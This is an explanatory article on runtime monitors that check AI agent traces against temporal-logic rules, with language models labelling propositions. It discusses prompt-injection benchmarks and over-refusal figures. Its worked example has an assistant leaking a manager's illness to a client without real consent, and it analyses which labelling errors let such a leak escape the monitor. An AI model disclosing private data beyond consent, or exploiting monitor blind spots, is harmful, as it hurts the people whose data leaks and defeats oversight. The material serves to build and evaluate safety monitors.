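# Temporal-logic monitors for AI agents when a learned classifier judges the propositions

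## Traces, temporal formulas and the monitors that check them

A temporal-logic monitor is a program that checks a record of what a system has done against a rule about order or timing, for example that no payment goes out before a manager approves it. Engineers have run such monitors on ordinary software for more than twenty years, and researchers now apply them to agents built on large language models. In ordinary software, the facts that a rule mentions come from the program itself, such as whether a thread holds a lock. With an agent, many of the facts must be read from free text. A trained model has to judge, for example, whether an email gives away something private or whether a user agreed to that. The model can make mistakes, so the monitor may apply an exact rule to incorrect inputs.

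A simpler alternative is to give a language model the whole record and the rule and ask for a verdict. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested this on synthetic records with a rule of the form "A happens, and later B happens". The smaller models began to lose accuracy once A and B were about ten steps apart. The strongest models tested handled that rule but lost accuracy in the same way on a more complex one. Newer models may do better. The distance between A and B doesn't affect a formal monitor's accuracy, provided the monitor receives correct information about when each occurs.

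### What a trace records

A tool-using agent is a language model that can call functions, for example to read a mailbox, move money or edit a document. The model chooses which functions to call, with what arguments and in what order. Its trace is the time-ordered record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results. The monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) read only this trace, not the model's internal reasoning.

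A monitor needs simpler input than raw text, so its designer fixes a finite set of propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "this step sends a message outside the company". A labeller, which may be a few lines of code or a language model, assigns the truth values. The trace becomes a sequence of sets a₁ a₂ a₃ …, where aᵢ contains the propositions true at step i.

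Some propositions are structural, meaning code can evaluate them from the tool call or its recorded fields. The framework in *AgentLTL* (2026) uses only structural propositions, each grounded in the recorded call and its response. Other propositions are learned, meaning a trained model judges whether they are true. The monitor in *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model as the labeller because the task and some of the tool outputs are in natural language.

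The recorded runs that researchers share suggest that less of what matters is structural than one might hope. Kekatos and colleagues searched for explicit approvals among the tool calls in 6,899 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in content the agent reads, and found none. They found six in STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from individually harmless calls. When they searched the users' messages in STAC instead, a loose keyword match found approval language in 70 attacks and a stricter one in 39, so the count depended on how they read the text. The approval came before the harmful step in only three.

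These are collections of attacks, and in AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, so has no later turn in which to approve anything. But τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a policy that requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes a record, and in 1,039 of 1,980 runs the user gives permission before the change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a monitor has to detect that permission from the user's text. Roughly 29% of the STAC cases are also harmful only in their wording, which structural monitoring cannot judge.

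### Three temporal languages

Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes ordinary logic, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that refer to later steps. Two of them are basic. Xφ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i+1. φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k. The rest are abbreviations: Fφ ("eventually") is true U φ, and Gφ ("always") is ¬F¬φ. A company that wants its purchasing agent to pay its bills could write

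G(invoice → F paid)

which requires that after every invoice a payment comes at the same step or later. It does not matter whether the gap is one step or a thousand.

Past-time LTL can refer to earlier steps, which suits rules about permission. Its main operator here is Oφ ("once"), which holds at step i if φ held at step i or at some earlier step. The rule "no deletion without earlier approval" becomes G(delete → O approval). One of the STAC records that Kekatos and colleagues replayed contains four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation of the deletion and the deletion. A rule of this form reports no violation on that record, because the approval precedes the deletion. The same kind of rule reports a violation on another record, which contains a data export but no approval.

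Past-time formulas are cheap to check. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, built their method on the fact that each past operator needs only the step before:

Oφ holds at step i if and only if φ holds at step i, or i > 1 and Oφ holds at step i−1.

Their generated monitor therefore keeps only two rows of bits, one for the previous step and one for the current step, with an entry in each row for each part of the formula, so its memory does not grow with the trace. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) shows that the properties of the form "always, (something about the past)" are exactly the safety properties, the ones whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

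Neither language can express "consent for this particular file" or "within the last day". Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds both, by letting propositions take data values and by attaching time intervals to the operators. The rule that an export needs a consent for the same object no more than 24 hours old is

G ∀o (export(o) → O[0,24] consent(o)).

According to *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), O[0,24] holds if the time since some past occurrence of the event falls within the interval. Kekatos and colleagues ran this rule through MonPoly on a short log they had written themselves. Consent for object 1 arrives at hour 0, exports follow at hours 12 and 48, a second consent arrives at hour 50, and a third export follows at hour 60. The latest consent is 12, 48 and 10 hours old at the three exports, so MonPoly reports one violation, at hour 48.

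The extra expressiveness requires more memory. To evaluate "once", the monitor must store the times and data values of events that may still affect the result, rather than a single bit. Basin and colleagues report that MonPoly's storage is, in the worst case, polynomial in the length of the event stream so far. MonPoly also needs timestamps, which are missing from all three attack and risk benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues audited.

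### A rule and a six-step trace

The rule for the example is in past-time LTL:

G((send ∧ leak) → O consent)

In words, every outside message that leaks private data must have had consent earlier. "Send" is structural, since code can check whether the step calls an email tool and whether the recipient is outside the company. "Leak" and "consent" are learned. The rule is blunt because one consent covers every later message to anyone. A deployed version would more likely use MFOTL to tie the consent to a recipient and a piece of data, but a reader can check the blunt form by hand.

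Suppose an assistant handles a manager's calendar and email, and its operator has written definitions for two propositions. "Leak" is true at a step that reveals private information about the user, whatever the wording. "Consent" is true at a step where the user agrees to a disclosure after learning what the assistant would disclose.

| Step | What the trace records | send | leak | consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
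| 1 | The manager asks for Thursday's meeting with a client, Northgate, to move to another week | no | no | no |
| 2 | The assistant calls the calendar tool | no | no | no |
| 3 | The tool returns Thursday's other entry: "oncology clinic, second infusion" | no | no | no |
| 4 | The assistant offers to write to Northgate and explain why Thursday is impossible | no | no | no |
| 5 | The manager replies "fine, go on" | no | no | no |
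| 6 | The assistant emails Northgate that the manager is "partway through a hard course of treatment" | yes | yes | no |

Two of these labels are not obvious. The email in step 6 shares no telling word with the calendar entry, so a filter for "oncology" or "infusion" would pass it, yet anyone at Northgate who reads it will know that the manager is seriously ill. The reply "fine, go on" in step 5 is ambiguous. The manager has agreed to an email with an explanation, and somebody could argue that the explanation includes the reason. Under the operator's definition this is not consent, because the assistant never said that it would mention the treatment. If step 4 had asked permission to mention it, the same reply would have been consent. A labeller given only step 5 cannot distinguish these cases, which is why Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function over the whole history of inputs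 and outputs, and treat a function of the latest pair alone as the simplest case.

### Three verdicts

LTL defines truth on infinite traces, and a monitor has only ever seen a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, close the gap with a third truth value. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, their semantics, called LTL₃, gives the verdict

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u makes φ true;
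- violated, if every infinite continuation of u makes φ false;
- undecided, if some continuations make φ true and others make it false.

With only two values, a monitor would have to report "satisfied" or "violated" at step 1 of the example, when the manager has only asked to move a meeting. Either answer would mislead, because the assistant may still leak something or may still ask first. By definition, no later event can change a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". A monitor that follows this semantics also reports a violation at the first step where one is unavoidable.

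Monitors can never give a final verdict on some formulas. After any finite trace, G(invoice → F paid) can still turn out true, if the agent pays whatever is outstanding and every later invoice, or false, if a new invoice arrives and is never paid. Where a run has a definite end, designers can use a different semantics, LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which gives a plain yes or no on the complete record. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), defines the safety of an agent's plan this way, since a plan is a finite list of actions. Under LTLf, a plan that ends with an unpaid invoice violates the formula.

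Papers differ on whether a formula describes forbidden or required behavior. The formulas in *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector of attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety training over several messages, describe the forbidden pattern, so satisfying a formula raises the alarm. MonPoly likewise takes the negation of the policy as input. In the example, the formula states what should hold, so the verdict "violated" raises the alarm.

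### Checking the trace with an automaton

A monitor automaton is a finite set of states with a verdict attached to each. It reads one set of propositions per step and moves along the matching arrow. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, uses the standard name for a machine whose output depends only on its current state, a Moore machine. The rule of the example needs three states:

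- From "undecided", a step with consent leads to "satisfied".
- From "undecided", a step with send and leak but without consent leads to "violated".
- Every other step leaves the automaton in "undecided".
- "Satisfied" and "violated" have no way out.

On the six-step trace, the automaton starts in "undecided" and stays there through steps 1 to 5, since none of them contains consent or an outside message. At step 6, send and leak are true and consent is false, so the automaton moves to "violated". If step 5 had been real consent, the automaton would have moved to "satisfied" there, and the email at step 6 would not have changed that.

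Bauer and colleagues draw the same three-state machine for a C++ rule that no thread may start until initialisation has finished, written ¬spawn U init. Their general construction builds two Büchi automata, which read infinite traces, one for the formula and one for its negation. It then marks the states from which some accepting continuation exists. If the trace so far leads to no marked state in the formula's automaton, the verdict is "violated"; if it leads to none in the negation's automaton, the verdict is "satisfied". Combining the two automata into a single deterministic machine and minimising it yields the smallest possible monitor.

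In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This growth seems to matter little in practice. Bauer and colleagues found that almost all monitors for a standard collection of software engineering specification patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

### Checking the trace by progression

Progression does the same job without an automaton. After each step the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the formula shrinks to "true" or "false", the monitor has its verdict. Writing prg(φ, a) for the result of progressing φ through a step with proposition set a, the main rules are:

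- prg(p, a) is true if p is in a, and false otherwise.
- "Not", "and" and "or" pass through: prg(φ ∧ ψ, a) = prg(φ, a) ∧ prg(ψ, a), for instance.
- prg(Gφ, a) = prg(φ, a) ∧ Gφ.
- prg(φ U ψ, a) = prg(ψ, a) ∨ (prg(φ, a) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Alamdari and colleagues give the example F(pickup ∧ X F putdown), which means "pick something up and later put it down". Once a pickup occurs, the formula reduces to F putdown, because only the putdown remains.

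These rules cover operators that look forward, so the example needs a forward-looking equivalent. Saying that every leaking message has consent at or before it is the same as saying that no leaking message occurs before the first consent. In symbols this is ¬(send ∧ leak) W consent, where W ("weak until") works like U except that consent need never come. Its progression rule has the same shape:

prg(φ W ψ, a) = prg(ψ, a) ∨ (prg(φ, a) ∧ (φ W ψ)).

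We call the formula R. At step 1, consent is false and ¬(send ∧ leak) is true, so the result is false ∨ (true ∧ R), which simplifies to R. Steps 2 to 5 give the same result. At step 6, consent is false and ¬(send ∧ leak) is false, so the result is false ∨ (false ∧ R), which simplifies to false, so the trace violates the formula. With real consent at step 5, the first disjunct would have been true and R would have reduced to true at that step.

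The C++ rule has the same automaton, even though its until is strong rather than weak, because the two operators differ only on infinite traces in which the awaited event never occurs and nothing forbidden happens. A finite trace can't establish that neither will ever happen.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language-based systems because each rule keeps its own readable form. An operator can add or drop a rule during a run, see which one failed, and put the remaining obligation into the agent's prompt. But progression sometimes misses a verdict. For example, no trace can satisfy Gp ∧ F¬p ("p always holds and at some point fails"), so LTL₃ gives "violated" before the first step. Progression through a step where p is true returns the formula unchanged, so the monitor reports "undecided" for as long as p holds. Such formulas rarely occur in real specifications, and R is not one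 of them.

### One run or every run

Everything above is runtime verification, which checks one running or recorded execution against a formula. Model checking instead checks every execution that a model of the system allows, before the system runs. Bauer and colleagues describe runtime verification as checking whether a single trace belongs to the set of permitted traces, and model checking as checking whether all of the system's traces do, which is usually much harder to compute. Model checking also needs a precise description of the system, whereas a monitor can watch a black box. This is the main attraction for agents, whose behaviour comes from a neural network that nobody can write down as a small set of states. However, a clean verdict from a monitor covers only the run it checked. Havelund and Roşu accepted this limit because they believed software engineers would give up coverage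 to get a method that scales.

### Correct observation

The classical theory takes the sets a₁ a₂ a₃ … as given. In the Java programs that Havelund and Roşu monitored, inserted code reports when a proposition about the program's variables changes, and a proposition counts as true exactly when it holds in the program's state. Later work by Bollig partly relaxes this assumption by studying observers who see only some of the propositions, though what they see is always true. When a fault is invisible, the observer has to infer it from visible events that occur only after a fault.

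A learned proposition breaks the assumption differently, because the label is present but may be wrong. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the final verdicts of their progression monitor are correct, but only "given a perfect labeling function", one that never assigns an incorrect proposition and never omits a relevant one. Neither the automaton nor the rewriting rules check the labels. If a labeller mistakes "fine, go on" for consent, both methods return "satisfied" at step 5 and keep that verdict after the email is sent. If it labels consent correctly but does not recognise the paraphrase as a leak, both methods still return "undecided" when the trace ends. In both cases, the client learns of the manager's illness and the monitor raises no alarm.

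## How a model decides whether a proposition is true

Automata and progression both start from a set of true propositions at each step. Alamdari and colleagues describe whatever supplies that set as a labelling function,

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2ᴾ,

where I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O the set of its possible outputs and P the set of propositions. It maps the history so far to the propositions that are true at the latest step.

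Code can also assign wrong labels. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to sort tool calls into classes such as approvals and payments. The keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging app Slack, and some calls that only read data were counted as approvals or payments. Fixing both mistakes, with the formulas and traces unchanged, raised the monitor's detection rate for successful AgentDojo attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs on which it fired from 31.7% to 29.3%. A programmer can find such mistakes by reading the code and fix them permanently. When a language model assigns the labels, there is no line of code to correct, and the labels depend on several choices the designer makes before the monitor runs.

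### From a question to a truth value

The designer first needs a question to ask the model about each proposition. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for chatbot answers. Its labelling prompt contains the user's request, the chatbot's response, and the name and a one-sentence description of one proposition, and asks for a single token, "True" or "False". The description has to contain the whole definition. If the description of "leak" left out the operator's words "whatever the wording", a model might look for the word "oncology" and answer "False" for the email to Northgate at step 6.

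The designer also decides how much of the trace to include. PL-Guard's prompt covers one request and one response, which would not be enough to judge "consent" at step 5. Including the whole trace solves that problem but costs more and makes the relevant line harder to find. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses programs to select a passage, such as one message or one section of a long log, and sends the model only that passage and a question. Because the model doesn't receive the policy, each question must include the relevant definitions and exceptions.

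Next comes a score. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chatterji and colleagues take the probability of "True", q_T, and the probability of "False", q_F, and rescale them so that they add up to one:

p̂ = q_T / (q_T + q_F).

Suppose that for the email at step 6 the model gives "True" a probability of 0.31 and "False" 0.19. The score for "leak" is then 0.31/0.50 = 0.62. The other half of the probability is spread over tokens that are neither answer, and it does not affect the score. Probabilities of 0.0031 and 0.0019 would also give 0.62, even though 99.5% of the model's probability would be on something other than an answer. Detecting such cases requires also recording q_T + q_F. The method takes little compute because the model generates at most a few tokens for each proposition and can reuse its processing of the shared text.

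A monitor for ordinary LTL needs a truth value, so the last step labels the proposition true if the score p̂ is at least a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, the email counts as a leak and the monitor reports a violation, but with τ = 0.7, the email doesn't count as a leak and the verdict stays "undecided" to the end of the trace.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is the obvious default, but it makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Let a wrong "true" cost c₁ and a wrong "false" cost c₂. If the proposition is true with probability p, answering "true" has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁ and answering "false" has an expected cost of p·c₂. "True" is therefore the cheaper answer when

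p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If overlooking a leak is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless email, the threshold for "leak" should be 1/10. For "consent", a wrong "true" is the worse error because it permits every later disclosure in the run, while a wrong "false" leads at worst to an unnecessary alarm. If the wrong "true" is nine times as bad, the threshold for "consent" should be 9/10.

This calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the steps the labeller scores at 0.8 really have the property. Chatterji and colleagues state that their scores are not calibrated, and they suggest several remedies for future work, including temperature scaling and a learned affine correction. Both act on z = ln(q_T/q_F), which gives the score p̂ = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Temperature scaling divides z by a positive constant T, which the designer fits on examples with known labels.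 With T = 2, an overconfident score of 0.88 becomes 0.73. Dividing by T doesn't change the sign of z, so each score stays on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore improves calibration without changing any label assigned at a threshold of 0.5. The affine correction replaces z with az + b. The constant b moves the point where the score crosses 0.5, so it can correct a model that answers "True" too readily.

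A designer can also skip the probabilities and pick the threshold directly from labelled examples. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, a system with thresholds chosen to catch as many unsafe outputs as possible while keeping false alarms below a limit set by the user. In its tests on mathematics, one model scored the solutions and another, OpenAI's o3-mini, decided which were correct, so the limit on false alarms is only as reliable as o3-mini's labels. That is a small concern in mathematics, but for the proposition "leak", someone would first have to label a few hundred emails, and the threshold would reflect that person's idea of what is private.

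### What PL-Guard gained and lost

PL-Guard checks one response at a time and uses no temporal operators, but like a temporal monitor, it separates labelling from logic. A language model scores up to 24 propositions, and ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities, combines the scores through written rules. A threshold of 0.5 applies to each rule's result, not to the individual propositions. If any rule for unsafe answers passes the threshold, the system refuses or rewrites the response. If none does but a rule for needless refusals passes, the system answers the question instead of refusing. Otherwise it keeps the original response.

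Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous. Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts for which the system gave harmful help, and over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that it refused or answered with needless limits.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
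| Policy text added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help once, compared with 12 times for the judge and 44 times with no guardrail. It also refused 36 harmless questions, compared with 13 for the judge. The same model, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, wrote the answers, acted as the judge and scored the propositions, so the difference comes from how each system used it. These results don't show that PL-Guard recognises harm better, because it gives priority to its safety rules, and a judge told to be equally strict might have had similar results. Comparing the two systems at the same rate of refusing harmless questions would settle this, but the experiment used only one threshold.

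The percentages also depend on another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which graded the answers. A simple text-pattern check of the same PL-Guard answers put over-refusal at 34.0%, though Chatterji and colleagues consider that check too crude because it can count a caveat as a refusal. Splitting the policy into more propositions reduced unsafe compliance slightly, from 2.0% with 4 propositions to 0.5% with 16, a difference of three prompts. The rate was still 0.5% with 24 propositions.

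Calibration matters more when a system combines scores, as one published example shows. A user asks how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refuses. The labeller gives 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". ProbLog multiplies them and gets 0.54 for over-refusal, just enough to overturn the refusal. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would lower the scores to 0.72 and 0.56. Both are still above 0.5, but their product is 0.40, so the refusal would stand.

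### Why a leak is hard to recognise

In another published example, the user asks how to obtain another person's official record. The labeller scored "the request is harmful" at 0.060 and "the response gives harmful instructions" at 0.107, so the probability of unsafe compliance was 0.006 and PL-Guard kept the draft. The final answer directed the user to the appropriate government office. XSTest classes the prompt as unsafe, and the evaluator counted the answer as a failure. Chatterji and colleagues agree that their labeller missed the privacy risk, but say that sending someone to an authorised channel is arguably safe. Informed people can therefore disagree about the correct label even for a single question with no history.

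An agent's trace makes the question harder. Whether the email at step 6 is a leak depends on the recipient, since the same sentence would reveal nothing to the manager's own clinic. It also depends on the purpose, since the manager may be happy for an insurer to use the treatment dates to pay a claim but unhappy for the same insurer to use them to price a new policy. Earlier messages can change the answer in either direction. If the manager told Northgate about the illness last month, the email discloses little. If an assistant wrote to Northgate about the treatment in March, then "Thursday is off, same reason as in March" is a disclosure even though none of its words are private.

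Some of this information is missing from the trace. A labeller can read the recipient's address and the earlier messages, if the designer includes them, but it usually has to guess what the manager told Northgate over the phone. Even with every fact available, two careful readers may disagree, since one may think that mentioning "treatment" without a diagnosis is discreet enough, while the manager may be furious. When a labeller disagrees with a reference label in a case like this, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

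For the record request, Chatterji and colleagues suggest narrower propositions: whether the record belongs to a third party, whether the user has authorisation, and whether the answer explains a procedure. "Leak" could be split up in the same way. "The message refers to someone's health" and "the message identifies that person" are easier to judge than "the message leaks private data", and code can check the recipient's address. But each additional proposition the classifier judges is another label it can get wrong, and somebody still has to decide which combination counts as a leak.

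The record request is a single case, so it can't show how often models misjudge leaks in agent traces. Alamdari and colleagues measured labelling accuracy, but on simulated deliveries, cooking and science tasks, where code can compute the right label from the state of the simulation. Their figures are a better guide than the record request to how labelling and logic work together. But no such code exists for "leak", so the figures are a poor guide to how well a model would label the Northgate email.

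### TRAC

Alamdari and colleagues call their monitor TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It starts with the rule as an LTL formula ψ₀ and repeats a short loop at every step t:

1. The agent receives an input iₜ and produces an output oₜ.
2. The labeller returns the set of true propositions, S = L(i₁, o₁, …, iₜ, oₜ).
3. Progression rewrites the formula: ψₜ = prg(ψₜ₋₁, S).
4. If the formula has changed, TRAC stores the step, its text, its labels and the new formula in a list called the witness.
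5. TRAC reports the verdict for ψₜ, together with the witness.

The witness lets a reviewer check the labels behind a verdict. If the labeller mistakes "fine, go on" for consent, the witness has one entry containing those words, the label "consent" and the formula "true", so the reviewer can see the mistake. But if the labeller misses the leak at step 6, the formula never changes and the witness stays empty, so a reviewer who checks only witnesses will never find this kind of error.

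TRAC's soundness theorem guarantees its final verdicts only if the labeller is perfect. It does not bound how many verdicts would be wrong if, say, 2% of the labels were wrong. To allow for noisy labels, Alamdari and colleagues used a variant in their experiments that resets the formula after each final verdict.

#### The audit experiment

The main experiment compared methods for finding rule violations in the logs of language-model agents. It used three text-based simulations. In IPC-Trucks, an agent delivers 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. In TextWorld, it cooks a meal under four rules, one of which allows it to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, it measures temperatures under five rules, one of which requires it to walk through a door immediately after opening it. The agents were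 told the rules but could still break them.

Alamdari and colleagues compared four auditors on these logs:

- a language model that reads the log and the rules in English;
- the same, with one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule;
- the same again, with a list of the propositions that are really true at each step and an instruction to trust it;
- TRAC, with a language model as the labeller.

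Each auditor's score was its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its findings that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds), averaged over 40 runs. TRAC scored highest throughout. Even with a small model as the labeller, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The third auditor's scores explain most of this result. Perfect labels, which were better than TRAC's, did not reliably raise them. The judges must therefore have lost much of their accuracy after recognising the facts, when they had to track order and timing across many rules. The tests on synthetic records support this. Accuracy fell with the distance between events, and it also fell, again first for the smaller models, as the number of simultaneous rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects. Restating the rule in more precise English,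 or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help. A labeller inside TRAC only answers narrow questions about one step, which a small model can often do almost as well as a large one, and exact code tracks the order and timing.

Two features of the experiment favour TRAC. The reference verdicts came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels, so if a formula and its English version differ slightly, any resulting disagreement counts as the judge's error. The knife rule shows how exact the match must be, since a violation counts only at the fourth step after the agent takes the knife. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better judges. Neither point explains why perfect labels failed to help the models that were tested.

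#### How accurate the labels were

Alamdari and colleagues also compared the labels themselves with the ones that code computed from the simulations.

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
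| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper concludes that language models are highly effective labellers. That seems fair for TextWorld and ScienceWorld, but on IPC-Trucks more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. Accuracy hardly depends on the model, although the largest model makes fewer than half as many errors as the smallest in TextWorld and almost as many on IPC-Trucks.

The paper gives no reason for this. If the truck propositions were simply difficult, stronger models should have done better, so the cause is more likely something that all six models shared. They may all have lacked the necessary information. Several of the truck rules depend on whether a storage area is free, where the truck is, or whether a package has already left it. These facts build up over many earlier actions, and the reference labels came from the simulation's state, which records them. The models,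 however, were prompted to judge whether an action uses an item or performs an act. Nobody can tell from the line "load package 7 into area a2" whether area a1 is empty. The prompt and the reference code may also have defined some propositions differently. Rerunning the experiment with the truck's current state in the prompt would help to separate these explanations. A better model would not fix the labels under either one.

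High accuracy can also mislead when an event is rare. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails and one of them leaks private data. A labeller that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but misses the leak. Alamdari and colleagues report a single accuracy for each model and simulation, without separating wrong "true" labels from wrong "false" ones, so even an accuracy of 0.99 doesn't show how often the labeller caught a rare event. TRAC still beat the judges on IPC-Trucks with about 22% of its labels wrong, which suggests that many of those errors didn't change a verdict.

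#### Using the labels to intervene

In a further experiment, TRAC steered the agents instead of auditing them. An extended version samples possible continuations three steps ahead, runs the monitor on each and estimates the probability of a violation. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system can choose the least risky of five sampled actions, add the outstanding obligation to the agent's prompt, or take the action from a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. Alamdari and colleagues counted the violations with perfect labels, so labelling errors in the count can't explain the reduction. In such a system, a wrong label can change what the agent does next as well as make a report inaccurate.

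### Other ways to connect rules to model judgements

ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a system built to protect web agents, starts a stage earlier, with the policy documents. GPT-4o extracts rules from regulations and company handbooks and writes them as LTL formulas. The system then tries to improve the propositions before anyone labels them. It treats a proposition as vague if its text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is close to those of many other propositions. It rates a rule by its vaguest proposition, and GPT-4o can then rewrite vague rules more concretely or split them up. This process should flag a proposition like "the agent handles data responsibly", but it might miss "leak", which can be distinct from all the others and still hard to judge.

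At run time, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for the proposed action, and a model plans how to use tools to establish each proposition. Each proposition is labelled true or false, and ShieldAgent then represents uncertainty with learned weights on the rules. It allows the action if taking it, compared with not taking it, changes the probability of a safe state by at least a set margin. PL-Guard instead uses uncertain propositions and fixed rules. Chen and colleagues introduced rule weights to handle badly extracted rules, and weights suit that purpose. They are less suited to labelling errors, because a weight is the same for every trace, whereas a labeller's confidence can vary from one email to the next.

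Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Both rates are for whole verdicts, so the 9.9% of violated rules that ShieldAgent missed is not a labelling error rate. It may miss a violation because of a wrong label, a badly extracted rule, or a failure to look up the right rule.

TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented at a conference on AI verification in July 2026, is closer to the monitors of the previous section. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using past-time temporal logic to enforce constraints on a conversation up to the current point, and as dealing with semantic grounding, the link between ordinary language and the symbols in a formula. CaMeLoT itself checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Its labels come from code, which marks a recipient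 as trusted or untrusted according to where the address came from. That label is useful for the Northgate email, but it doesn't settle whether the client should hear about the manager's illness.

SCOPE, by Mazza and Levi, goes furthest in fitting the questions to the model that answers them. It turns a written policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions to a small model and combines the answers, so ordinary code replaces temporal logic. The first version of the program sends the entire policy as a single question. When the program gives a wrong verdict on an example, a stronger model works backwards through the code to find which answers would have to change to correct it, then reads the passages that the small model received. It may reword a question, split it in two or change the code. Other models generate new examples on which the program is likely to depart from the policy.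 The finished program contains more questions when the small model is weaker.

Mazza and Levi compared several methods on four policy tasks of 163 to 371 examples each, and SCOPE had the highest average accuracy. When they repeated a run, SCOPE's verdicts stayed nearly the same, while large reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs. Stable verdicts make a monitor easier to audit, but a small model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

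The method of finding errors can also miss some. During the search, only the final verdicts have known correct values, so the system looks for a wrong answer only when the verdict is wrong, and it has to infer which answer that was. In the Northgate example, a labeller that misses the leak and also mistakes "fine, go on" for consent produces the same verdict as one that misses only the leak. If the labeller makes both errors, repairing only the question about leaks would not change the verdict, because the false consent would still excuse the email.

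## Which labelling errors change the verdict

In the example, a false consent label at step 5 or a missed leak at step 6 is enough to hide the violation, but other errors have no effect. For instance, if the labeller calls step 3 a leak because the calendar tool returned the words "oncology clinic", the verdict stays the same because step 3 sends nothing outside the company. A designer can work out from the rule which way each kind of error can change the verdict and how long the effect lasts, without knowing how often the labeller makes that error.

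### The direction of an error

A proposition has positive polarity in a formula if making it true at more steps can change the formula from false to true but never from true to false. It has negative polarity if only the reverse can happen. Once every a → b is rewritten as ¬a ∨ b, the polarity is positive if an even number of negations apply to the proposition and negative if the number is odd. The temporal operators don't affect the count, because making φ true at more steps never makes Gφ, Fφ or Oφ false at a step where it was true.

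The rule of the example becomes

G(¬(send ∧ leak) ∨ O consent).

One negation applies to "leak" and none to "consent", so "leak" is negative and "consent" is positive. The four possible errors follow from this:

| Error | Pushes the rule towards | Possible result | When it changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed leak | true | miss | the step sends an outside message and nobody has consented |
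| False leak | false | false alarm | the step sends an outside message and nobody has consented |
| False consent | true | miss | a leaking message goes out at that step or later, without real consent |
| Missed consent | false | false alarm | a leaking message goes out at that step or later, and the labeller has found no other consent |

If the formula describes the forbidden behaviour, as in SpecGuard, every proposition's polarity is reversed, but the monitor also raises the alarm when the formula is satisfied rather than when it is violated. The two reversals cancel out, so a leak that the classifier misses still leads the monitor to miss the violation.

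The direction of the labelling errors also limits how the three verdicts can be wrong. If a labeller's only errors are missing leaks and inventing consents, then however the run continues, the labelled events satisfy the rule whenever the real events do. A "violated" verdict means that no continuation can make the labelled events satisfy the rule, so no continuation can make the real events satisfy it either. Such a labeller can therefore cause misses but never false alarms. By the same argument, a labeller that only invents leaks and misses consents can cause false alarms but never misses. If a labeller makes errors in both directions, neither guarantee holds, though two errors can cancel out. For example, if the manager consents and the labeller misses both the consent and the leak, the monitor correctly raises no alarm.

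The six-step trace has twelve learned labels, one for "leak" and one for "consent" at each step. Reversing any one of seven would hide the violation. These are the "leak" label at step 6 and the "consent" labels at all six steps. If step 4 had asked permission to mention the treatment, so that the reply in step 5 was real consent, only reversing the "consent" label at step 5 would change the final verdict. The two cases differ because the operator "once" accepts consent from any earlier step. Each additional step before the email therefore adds another "consent" label that could hide the violation if it were falsely positive.

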